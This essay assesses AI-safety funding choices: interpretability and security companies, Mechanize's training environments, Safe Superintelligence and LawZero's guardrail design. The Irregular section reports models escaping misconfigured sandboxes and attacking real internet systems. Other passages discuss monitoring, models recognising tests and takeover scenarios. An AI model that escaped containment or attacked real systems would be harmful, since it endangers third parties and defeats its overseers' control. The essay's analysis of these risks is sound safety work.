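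A company in this business also gains if people believe that interpretability is close to working. In October a Goodfire researcher, Nick Cammarata, published a 26,000-word post arguing that neural networks may be much easier to understand than researchers had thought. One of his examples was a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats. He now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, thought it gave the public too optimistic a view of the field, which by his estimate can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Cammarata may be right, but a politician who hears only his side could conclude that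 the labs will soon understand what happens inside their models.

OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, although its main rival, Anthropic, was already one of the startup's backers. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

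A sale would have given Goodfire's tools to a lab that badly needed them, but it would also have ended Goodfire's independence, and other labs might have lost access to the tools. Goodfire reportedly refused an offer of about four times its February valuation, which is a good sign but doesn't guarantee that it will refuse the next one. Signs of drift would include an exclusive contract with one lab or a steady move of staff from monitoring to training. Goodfire could also show customers how to keep some detectors out of training and use them only for checking. It would be another bad sign if the company stopped caring whether they did.

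### Irregular

Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests AI models for dangerous hacking abilities. It builds sandboxes, closed computer environments where a model can attempt an attack without harming anyone. Irregular (2025) announced in September that it had raised $80 million and was already earning millions of dollars a year. A year later, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that the company had 50 employees and was raising more money from Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. Thrive is a large investor in OpenAI, one of Irregular's customers.

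The labs publicly rely on Irregular's test results. *Partnering with Irregular*, by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, notes that OpenAI cited these tests in the safety documents for several models, including GPT-5.

In the summer of 2026 it emerged that some of the sandboxes had not been closed, and that models under test had reached the internet and attacked real systems. Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), a hostile article with a useful timeline, dates Anthropic's first disclosure to July 30, followed within a week by OpenAI's and Meta's. Google reported a case in September. Irregular accepted part of the blame, saying that it had set up an internet connection wrongly and that its customers' software configurations had contributed.

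Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026) reports that in most cases no real damage followed. Google's models stopped on their own once they detected that they were breaking into a real website. Still, Irregular sells containment and failed to contain its customers' models. Because four labs used it as a supplier, all four had the problem.

Irregular's co-founder, Omer Nevo, told Globes that the company had lost no customers and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. The customers wanted Irregular to lead joint research on how to test powerful models safely. This may be reasonable, since few companies know more about what went wrong. But the labs had also shared the blame, and they may have had few other suppliers. Either way, donors and investors shouldn't assume that a safety company will lose business for unsafe work. A better check would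 be for Irregular to publish every failure on a fixed timetable, and for an outside team to test its sandboxes before it puts a powerful model in them.

Nevo also said that Irregular was "assisting in their training" to make the labs' models safer. A sandbox that sets a model a task and scores the result can be used for training as well as testing, and a model trained there to defend networks will probably learn something about attacking them. The clearest sign of drift at Irregular would be labs paying it mainly to improve their models rather than to find problems with them.

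### Mechanize

Another company, Mechanize, sells training environments openly and does not present itself as a safety company. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts AI progress, to start it in April 2025. "Our goal is to fully automate work," Besiroglu said in The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

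Mechanize builds simulated workplaces and sells them to the leading labs. A lab puts its model into one and gives it a task, such as finding a bug in a program. Software grades the result, and the lab uses the grade as a reward in reinforcement learning, so the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever worked. Mechanize does not train models itself. It is starting with software engineering, but eventually wants to make it possible to automate all valuable work.

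Mechanize grew quickly. By September 2025 it was offering engineers salaries of $500,000, and *Silicon Valley bets big on environments to train AI agents* (2025) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that it was already working with Anthropic. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* records that the company raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a $500 million valuation. The investors included Adam D'Angelo, one of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman.

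*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported the outcry that followed the launch. Many critics outside the safety community were angry about the plan to replace workers. People inside the community complained that a group funded largely by safety donors had produced a company for speeding up AI, and some compared it to Anthropic. They also doubted that anyone could automate ordinary work without helping labs to automate AI research. Others thought the reaction was overblown. They said that Epoch had never promised to be a safety organisation, that the founders had been open about their views, and that most startups with such grand aims fail.

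The founders have since defended themselves on three grounds. One is that full automation will happen whatever they do. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago, who co-founded another AI startup, quotes their claim that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or leave it to others. He replies that people have often steered technology. For example, ancient Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never built carts, and governments paid for solar and wind power long before it was competitive. He also asks why a company that believes its goal is inevitable has to recruit so hard.

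Even if Drago is wrong about history, the founders' argument doesn't answer the main complaint. They claim that the outcome is fixed, but not when it will happen, and by using the word "hasten" they concede that they expect to make it happen sooner. Anyone who thinks the world needs more time to prepare can accept the rest of the argument and still object to the company.

They next argue that the danger is unproven. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that a superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. The founders complain that the book offers parables instead of evidence, and that its theory makes no predictions that can be tested on today's models. They expect a long middle period in which AI is powerful enough to cause trouble but not to take over, and in which developers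 can find and fix faults, as engineers did with cars and planes.

This clearly states the trial-and-error scenario, which is a serious position. The escapes from Irregular's sandboxes fit it fairly well, since the labs found the problem before it did much harm. They also fit the opposing view, because four labs had failed to notice that their models were on the open internet. In the simple model of a safety gain and a speed-up, a company that only adds speed does less harm if trial and error works, but it still does harm, so the founders' argument requires speed itself to be good.

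In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend full automation, though they accept that it could push wages below what people need to live on. They expect most people to end up much better off anyway, thanks to faster medical progress, a far wider choice of goods and services, and income from investments. Their defence is weakest for people who own no investments, who would depend on somebody choosing to share.

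How much Mechanize speeds up AI depends on its rivals. One of them, Deeptune, told Fortune (2026) that it had built hundreds of environments for leading labs. In an Epoch newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. So without Mechanize, the labs would have bought environments from someone else. Suppose environments account for a fifth of AI progress.

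| Mechanize's share of the environments | Rivals would have replaced | Speed-up per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | Under 2 hours |
| 5% | 20% | About 3 days |

The low estimate seems more likely in such a crowded market. But a recruiting notice that accompanied Tallinn's interview with Hsu credits Mechanize with contributing to the breakthrough in frontier models' coding abilities. If that is true, the high estimate may be more accurate.

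The same notice offers $500,000 to an engineer who can build tests for misaligned behaviour. A company that wants to automate the economy as soon as possible is also hiring for alignment work, and a buyer can't tell from the product alone which kind of company made it.

### What Epoch's funders could have foreseen

Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* records that in February 2025, two months before Mechanize launched, Open Philanthropy recommended $4.1 million for Epoch over two years. The grant was for general support, as with OpenAI. Some critics later claimed that Open Philanthropy had in effect funded Mechanize, but there is no public evidence that Epoch's grants paid for the company or that Mechanize's founders built its product while employed at Epoch.

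A funder could have seen in February that a departure like this was possible, though no outsider could have known that these three people would leave in April. Barnett had argued in public against the usual case for AI risk. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, who stayed, had said in January that slowing down AI would be a mistake. That month Besiroglu also explained why Epoch had kept quiet about OpenAI's funding for FrontierMath, so the funder knew that a lab would pay for Epoch's skills.

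Those skills were the strongest clue. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a way to grade the answers, and a training environment is much the same, except that the grades are used to train the model. Once reinforcement learning became central to AI progress in late 2024, people who were good at writing hard, gradable tasks could expect large offers from industry.

The funder could have asked Epoch's leaders what they thought about speeding up AI and what they expected their staff to do next. It could also have agreed with them in advance on what would happen to unspent money if the group's aims changed. One suggestion after the launch was that a group in this position should offer to return unspent money. These steps would not have stopped three employees from resigning, and no funder should be able to prevent that.

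Hiring only people who share the donors' fears would have been a poor solution, because a forecasting group of only worried people would find it hard to convince anyone else. People on every side of the debate use Epoch's data, and the donors got the research they paid for. Mechanize is a downside to weigh against that research, but it doesn't show that the grant was a mistake.

### More companies, or more non-profits

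The first argument for more safety companies is the shortage of safety jobs. In 2023 safety organisations were turning away many applicants who could have contributed usefully, perhaps two to twenty for every opening by one rough guess. Some went to work on capabilities instead. New organisations could employ such applicants, and if one failed, its staff could take their experience elsewhere. Investors also have far more money than safety donors, and little of it would otherwise have gone to safety, so a company that raises $80 million from investors leaves donors' money free for other work.

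By 2026, salaries had become as much of an obstacle as the shortage of job openings. A company that sells to AI labs can come closer than METR to matching their salaries.

People who made this case in 2023 recognised that a safety organisation might switch to building AI, but thought the danger was limited because training a model near the frontier took at least about $50 million. Goodfire has raised four times that, though frontier training has also become much more expensive. Mechanize is a better counterexample because it can speed up other companies' work on frontier models for a few million dollars, without needing a frontier model of its own.

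The best argument for keeping the work non-profit comes from Dai's distinction between legible and illegible problems. Customers pay to fix problems they can see. A lab will buy protection against hackers or a cure for made-up facts, but not a solution to a danger its leaders don't recognise. A field made up of companies would therefore do a lot of the work that brings releases forward and very little of the work that Dai thinks most valuable. A non-profit can also publish results that would make a company lose its best customer, and it has no shareholders who could sell it for four times what they invested.

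Apollo Research, now a for-profit company, will be a useful test. It has been willing to refuse an assessment and to criticise OpenAI in public. If it does this less often as its investors expect more, its move to for-profit status will be a likely reason.

Security testing and monitoring seem well suited to companies, since labs already want them and a careful lab needs them at scale. Research on problems that labs would rather not hear about belongs in non-profits. Interpretability falls between the two, because the same discovery can help a lab sell a product or show that the product isn't safe.

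### Votes, products and charters

A small shareholder has very little influence over such a company once it becomes fashionable. At Goodfire's February valuation, $1 million bought 0.08% of the shares. At Irregular's proposed valuation, it would buy 0.07%. Mechanize sold less than 2% of its shares for the $9.1 million it raised in April. An investor has far more say at the start. Goodfire's first round was only $7 million, so someone offering $1 million could have asked for terms in return. Later, a safety-minded person would probably have more influence as a customer than as a shareholder.

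Acceleration is easier to track at a safety company than at a lab, because the company sells separate products. An investor can ask for revenue and staff numbers for each one.

| Product | Likely effect on capabilities | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring models in use | Small, unless it brings releases forward | What did the monitor catch, and did the lab delay anything? |
| Security tests | Small, if labs don't train on them | Does the contract forbid training on the tests? |
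| Tools for correcting a model's behaviour | Moderate | Do ordinary capability scores rise too? |
| Training environments | Large | Could the lab have bought the same thing elsewhere? |

If a company's revenue shifts towards the bottom of the table for two years running, the company is drifting from its stated mission. The categories can overlap, since a lab may use a good monitor to justify giving its agents more freedom.

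Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a form that requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. This makes it safer for them to turn down a lucrative offer, but doesn't require them to. In Delaware, where most American startups register, only shareholders with at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce the purpose. At Goodfire's February valuation, that would take $25 million worth of shares. Shareholders holding an ordinary majority of the votes can also drop the form, unless the company's charter requires a larger majority.

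Early investors who want recourse later therefore have to write it into the charter or the share terms while the company still needs them. They could ask for a veto over any sale to a lab, held by an independent body in the way that Anthropic's Trust holds its own special share. They could also ask for a ban on exclusive contracts, or a promise to publish the company's safety methods if a lab buys it. A founder with several eager investors may refuse these terms, but it is useful for an investor to learn that before investing.

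## New labs founded on safety, and the case of Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has rarely needed money badly enough that an investor could insist on safety terms. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy started it in June 2024 to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Within three months it had ten employees and had raised $1 billion.

### What SSI promised

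In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) called itself a "straight-shot" lab with one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. It said its business model would keep the work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever was firmer in a Bloomberg interview that GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes, saying SSI would "not do anything else" before building it. He said he meant "safe" in a sense like nuclear safety, not the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety.

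In the statement, SSI also promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ...". Someone who worries about acceleration would, by backing SSI, have to accept that speed in return for a safety lead that SSI has never defined. SSI has published no measure of its safety or its capabilities, so outsiders can't tell which is ahead.

The founders did not explain how they would pay the bills or earn their investors a return, as Hetzner (2024) noticed at the time.

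### The record so far

SSI raised its first $1 billion in September 2024 from venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024) reported that the investment was all cash, with none of the cloud computing credits that often make up part of such deals. A Reuters report in Business Day (2024) put SSI's value at $5 billion. Gross, then chief executive, said SSI planned to spend "a couple of years" on research and development before bringing a product to market.

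By April 2025 SSI had raised another $2 billion, and investors valued it at $32 billion, more than six times its valuation seven months earlier. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that Google's parent company and the chipmaker Nvidia had bought shares. SSI was then doing most of its research on Google's chips.

Meta tried to buy SSI that year. Sutskever told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that he refused, but that Gross "in some sense said yes" and was the only person from SSI to join Meta. Sutskever took over as chief executive. His refusal is decent evidence that he won't sell to the first large bidder, though a founder who expected the company to be worth far more later would also have refused.

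In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced a "substantial" investment in SSI without giving the amount. Verdict cites a Bloomberg report that it was $5 billion, which would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion. SSI said the deal would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). It also said its research had become "worth scaling".

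A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Gavin Baker, one of SSI's investors, expected its first model within days. SSI had not released one by November 25, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). It had not released a research paper either. FutureSearch gives SSI a 3% chance of releasing or announcing anything before 2027, and a 40% chance of doing neither through 2028.

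For more than two years, SSI has kept its promise not to sell products. That is easier for a company with generous investors and nothing ready to sell. It will be harder when SSI has a model that customers would pay for.

### The same promise in a different form

Sutskever also co-founded OpenAI, which made a similar promise in 2015. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it would not need to generate a financial return, so it could concentrate on benefiting humanity.

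| | OpenAI at its launch | SSI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-profit with a binding charitable purpose | Ordinary for-profit company |
| Money | Pledges from donors | Sales of shares to venture firms and chip makers |
| Publication | Encouraged researchers to publish | Nothing published so far |
| Outside oversight | State attorneys general, who enforce charity law | No special oversight |

OpenAI's early promise lasted only until it needed more money than donors would give. SSI has raised billions from the start, so it avoids that crisis. But it raised the money by selling shares, so it faces the pressure to produce a return that OpenAI's founders originally wanted to avoid.

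SSI also lacks the legal form that later gave regulators a way to intervene at OpenAI. It is an ordinary company, so it can change its plans whenever its directors and shareholders agree. If it decides to sell a chatbot next year, a donor or a regulator would have no obvious way to hold it to its founding statement.

SSI's simpler structure makes it harder for a board to remove the chief executive in a crisis, the way Sutskever and three other OpenAI directors briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023. People who trust Sutskever may welcome this, but it leaves everyone else without a safeguard, although that safeguard failed when OpenAI's board used it.

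SSI's secrecy extends a view Sutskever already held at OpenAI. In a 2016 email that OpenAI later published, he wrote that it would make sense for the lab to become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. SSI has been closed from the start, which keeps its methods from rivals but also from anyone who might find a flaw in them.

### Sutskever on gradual release

Sutskever was less sure of the straight shot by the time he spoke to Patel in November 2025. Asked whether it was still the plan, he answered, "Maybe." He still liked the idea of staying out of the market, where companies have to make difficult trade-offs to keep up with one another. But he said SSI might change course because superintelligence could take a long time and because there is value in letting the world see powerful AI. He thought people would change how they behave once they saw such a system at work, since future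 systems are hard to imagine from reading about them. He expected AI companies to become much more "paranoid" about safety once their systems felt powerful.

Sutskever added that even a straight shot would involve gradual release. He now compared superintelligence to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by working as one. He had previously pictured a mind that already knew how to do every job.

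This makes SSI's safety promise harder to keep. If a system keeps learning after release, a safety check before release doesn't cover what the system has become a year later. Patel pointed out that copies working in different jobs could also pool what they learned, so that one model would soon know how to do all those jobs. SSI would therefore have to keep checking its system while it is in use, which is much closer to what ordinary AI companies do than to SSI's original plan.

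FutureSearch treats the softer stance as a reason to expect a release eventually, but it misdates the interview to July 2026. Sutskever gave the interview eight months before the Nvidia deal, and SSI has released nothing in the year since. His remarks are therefore better evidence that he changed his mind than that SSI will release something.

### The case for a lab like SSI

Supporters can point out that SSI is trying something different from its rivals. Sutskever thinks current methods will "go some distance and then peter out" because today's models generalise badly: they cope poorly with situations unlike their training. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, while a model needs far more examples and still makes strange mistakes.

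He suspects that the same weakness makes alignment hard. A model may learn from its training how people want it to behave, then misapply that in new situations. Models that generalised as reliably as people do might hold on to human values as well as learn faster. Few labs are likely to prioritise this research if their current models are selling well.

A lab without customers can also focus entirely on research. Sutskever argued that SSI's $3 billion at the time went further than it seemed, because rivals spend much of their money running models for users and adding product features. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. The Nvidia money narrows the gap, but rivals' budgets have grown too. Sutskever's better argument was that researchers don't need the largest computer to show that a new idea works. The first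 transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, needed no more than 64 chips.

And because SSI has released nothing, it has probably put less pressure on its rivals than a lab with a popular chatbot would have.

### The case against

SSI is still one more company trying to build superintelligence as fast as it can. Sutskever told Patel that if SSI's approach worked, rivals would not know how SSI had done it, but would know that "something different is possible" and would try to work it out. A breakthrough at a careful lab could therefore start a new race even if the lab published nothing.

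SSI's ideas may also reach other labs through Nvidia. The two companies plan to use SSI's insights to improve the computing platforms that Nvidia sells to nearly everyone else building advanced AI.

Outsiders can't check whether SSI's approach is safer. SSI was not among the twelve companies METR counted as having published safety policies. Nvidia got what the announcement calls "rare access" to the research before investing, but it sells chips and had commercial reasons to view the research favorably. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* notes that the deal moved SSI away from chips made by Google, an increasingly serious competitor to Nvidia.

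Even the meaning of "safe" seems unsettled. Sutskever suggested to Patel that companies should build an AI that cares about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so this might be a poor way to keep humans in control. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best criterion. He also wanted some cap on the power of the strongest systems, but did not know how to impose one. He deserves credit for admitting this, but a lab that puts safety first should have a better answer before it multiplies its computing power by ten.

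Investors will also want their money back. Suppose they give SSI a 10% chance of success, expect to lose everything otherwise, and want to double their money on average. Success would then have to make the company worth

$32 billion × 2 ÷ 0.1 = $640 billion

A company can't reach that value by keeping its only product in the laboratory. The work may also take longer than SSI first suggested. Gross spoke in 2024 of a couple of years, but by late 2025 Sutskever expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build an AI that learns as well as a person and so becomes superhuman. Venture funds usually have to pay back their own investors in about ten years. Globes reported that some of SSI's investors were already pressing for progress towards a product. The report is weak evidence, because it gave no source for this and its main prediction failed, but such pressure would be unsurprising.

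### How the verdict depends on the scenario

In the earlier two-scenario model, support for a lab looked best if developers could make AI safe by trial and error. Unlike its rivals, SSI has avoided public trial and error. Its main claim is that it will take more care before releasing anything, and that care matters most if there is only one chance to get superintelligence right.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose someone's support raises by one percentage point the chance that SSI, rather than a rival, builds the first superintelligence, and also makes it arrive slightly sooner. If trial and error works, a rival's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and SSI's has an 8% chance, because SSI has had less practice with real users. If takeover is sudden, a rival's system has a 40% chance, and SSI's has a 20% chance if its approach is safer. The table shows the resulting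 change, in percentage points, in the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

| | Gain from SSI coming first | Cost of speed | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error works | 0.01 × (5 − 8) = −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Takeover is sudden and SSI is safer | 0.01 × (40 − 20) = +0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Takeover is sudden and SSI is no safer | 0.01 × (40 − 40) = 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Someone certain of sudden takeover should support SSI if they are more than 50% confident that its approach is safer, but someone who gives the two scenarios even odds would need to be more than 75% confident. People outside the company have never seen its research, so they probably can't justify that much confidence.

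If releasing models gradually gave SSI enough practice to match its rivals' 5%, the required confidence would fall from 75% to 60%. But the releases would also show rivals what was possible, which could increase the harm from faster AI development.

It is also quite possible that SSI will never matter much. A year after Sutskever predicted that current methods would peter out, the AI time horizons METR measures were still doubling every few months. FutureSearch expects SSI to reach the frontier around June 2030, and other labs may have built superintelligence by then. In that case, supporting SSI would mostly have wasted some talented people's time.

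### What the safety community can offer or refuse

The safety community has almost no financial leverage over SSI. A $10 million investment would be about 0.13% of what SSI has raised, and at a $32 billion valuation it would buy 0.03% of the shares. Labs like this can also easily replace that money. Nvidia, for example, has made what it calls a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines Lab, another new lab, as part of a deal to supply it with chips. Chipmakers have a reason to fund AI labs whatever the safety community thinks of them, because the labs spend much of the money on chips.

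What remains is to work at SSI, advise it or endorse it.

Working at SSI offers the most influence. It has only about 50 employees, so each can probably talk directly to Sutskever, who already worries about the dangers of AI. The influence discount should still be steep, because SSI has not said who, apart from its chief executive, could stop a release. An outside adviser's influence would be even less secure, since SSI could stop asking for advice.

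When an employee resigns, the lab keeps the ideas they contributed. If a confidentiality agreement prevents them from explaining why they left, the public learns little from the resignation. Anyone considering a job at SSI should therefore ask for a written right to take safety concerns to a regulator or an outside evaluator, including after leaving.

When SSI hires from a rival lab, it does little to speed up the field, but someone who leaves a safety non-profit for SSI stops sharing their knowledge publicly and uses it at a lab that promises to move as fast as possible.

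An endorsement could make more difference than money. In its first months, SSI said it was looking for people of "good character" who weren't interested in the hype. Such people may well care what safety researchers think of the company, and they can't judge its work before joining.

The community should therefore ask SSI for something in return for its support. SSI could publish a safety policy that defines what it means for safety to be "ahead". It could admit an evaluator on terms like Transluce's, with the right to report what SSI refused to show. It could name a body other than its chief executive with the power to stop a release. SSI has already shown its research to Nvidia when it wanted money and chips, which weakens any objection that inspections would expose its secrets.

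If SSI refuses all of this, safety researchers lose little by declining to recommend it, because they can reconsider if SSI later agrees. An engineer who joined on their advice may find it much harder to start again.

### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has tried to avoid these pressures by setting up a non-profit. He launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The backers included Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, so LawZero, unlike SSI, had the safety community's help in getting started.

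In September 2026, LawZero announced up to C$300 million in backing from the governments of Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that LawZero will spend the money on an office in Berlin and a partnership to secure computing power in Canada.

LawZero is working on what Bengio calls Scientist AI, which would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true given the evidence, rather than choose actions to reach a goal as an ordinary AI agent does. Other companies could use it as a guardrail for their agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was above a set limit. With a 1% limit, for example, the software would stop an agent from deleting a hospital's records if Scientist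 AI estimated a 3% chance of serious harm.

In July LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a paper with a formal safety case for this design, a mathematical argument that it would be safe under stated assumptions. This kind of argument avoids the problem of models recognising when they are being tested. But it applies to a real system only if the system meets the assumptions, which may be the hardest part to establish. Even so, LawZero has given outsiders an argument they can challenge, which SSI has not done despite having over 20 times the money.

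A system that only predicts can still be dangerous if misused. Someone could repeatedly ask it which of a thousand plans was most likely to succeed and have another program carry out that plan, so that the two programs together would be an agent. A good guardrail might also lead labs to release systems sooner, an effect Dai fears from work on legible problems.

LawZero's non-profit status doesn't guarantee that it will keep to its purpose. If Scientist AI has to be about as capable as the agents it guards, LawZero could need more money than its funders can give, as OpenAI came to need more than its donors could. Government funders also have their own aims. A minister who pays for domestic computing power may want a national AI industry in return, and a new government might want something else.

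Supporting LawZero still looks like a better bet than endorsing SSI. LawZero's purpose doesn't require it to build the most powerful agent first, so it should add less to the race. Donors can judge its published work before deciding whether to keep giving. They will have less influence over it from now on, because a $10 million gift is modest beside the new government money.

Donors could have more effect at younger organisations such as the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI). Its founders include cryptographers who want to define safety precisely and design systems that provably meet the definition, as their field did for secure communication. Before giving, donors should ask who would fund the research if it succeeded and suddenly needed a hundred times as much computing power.
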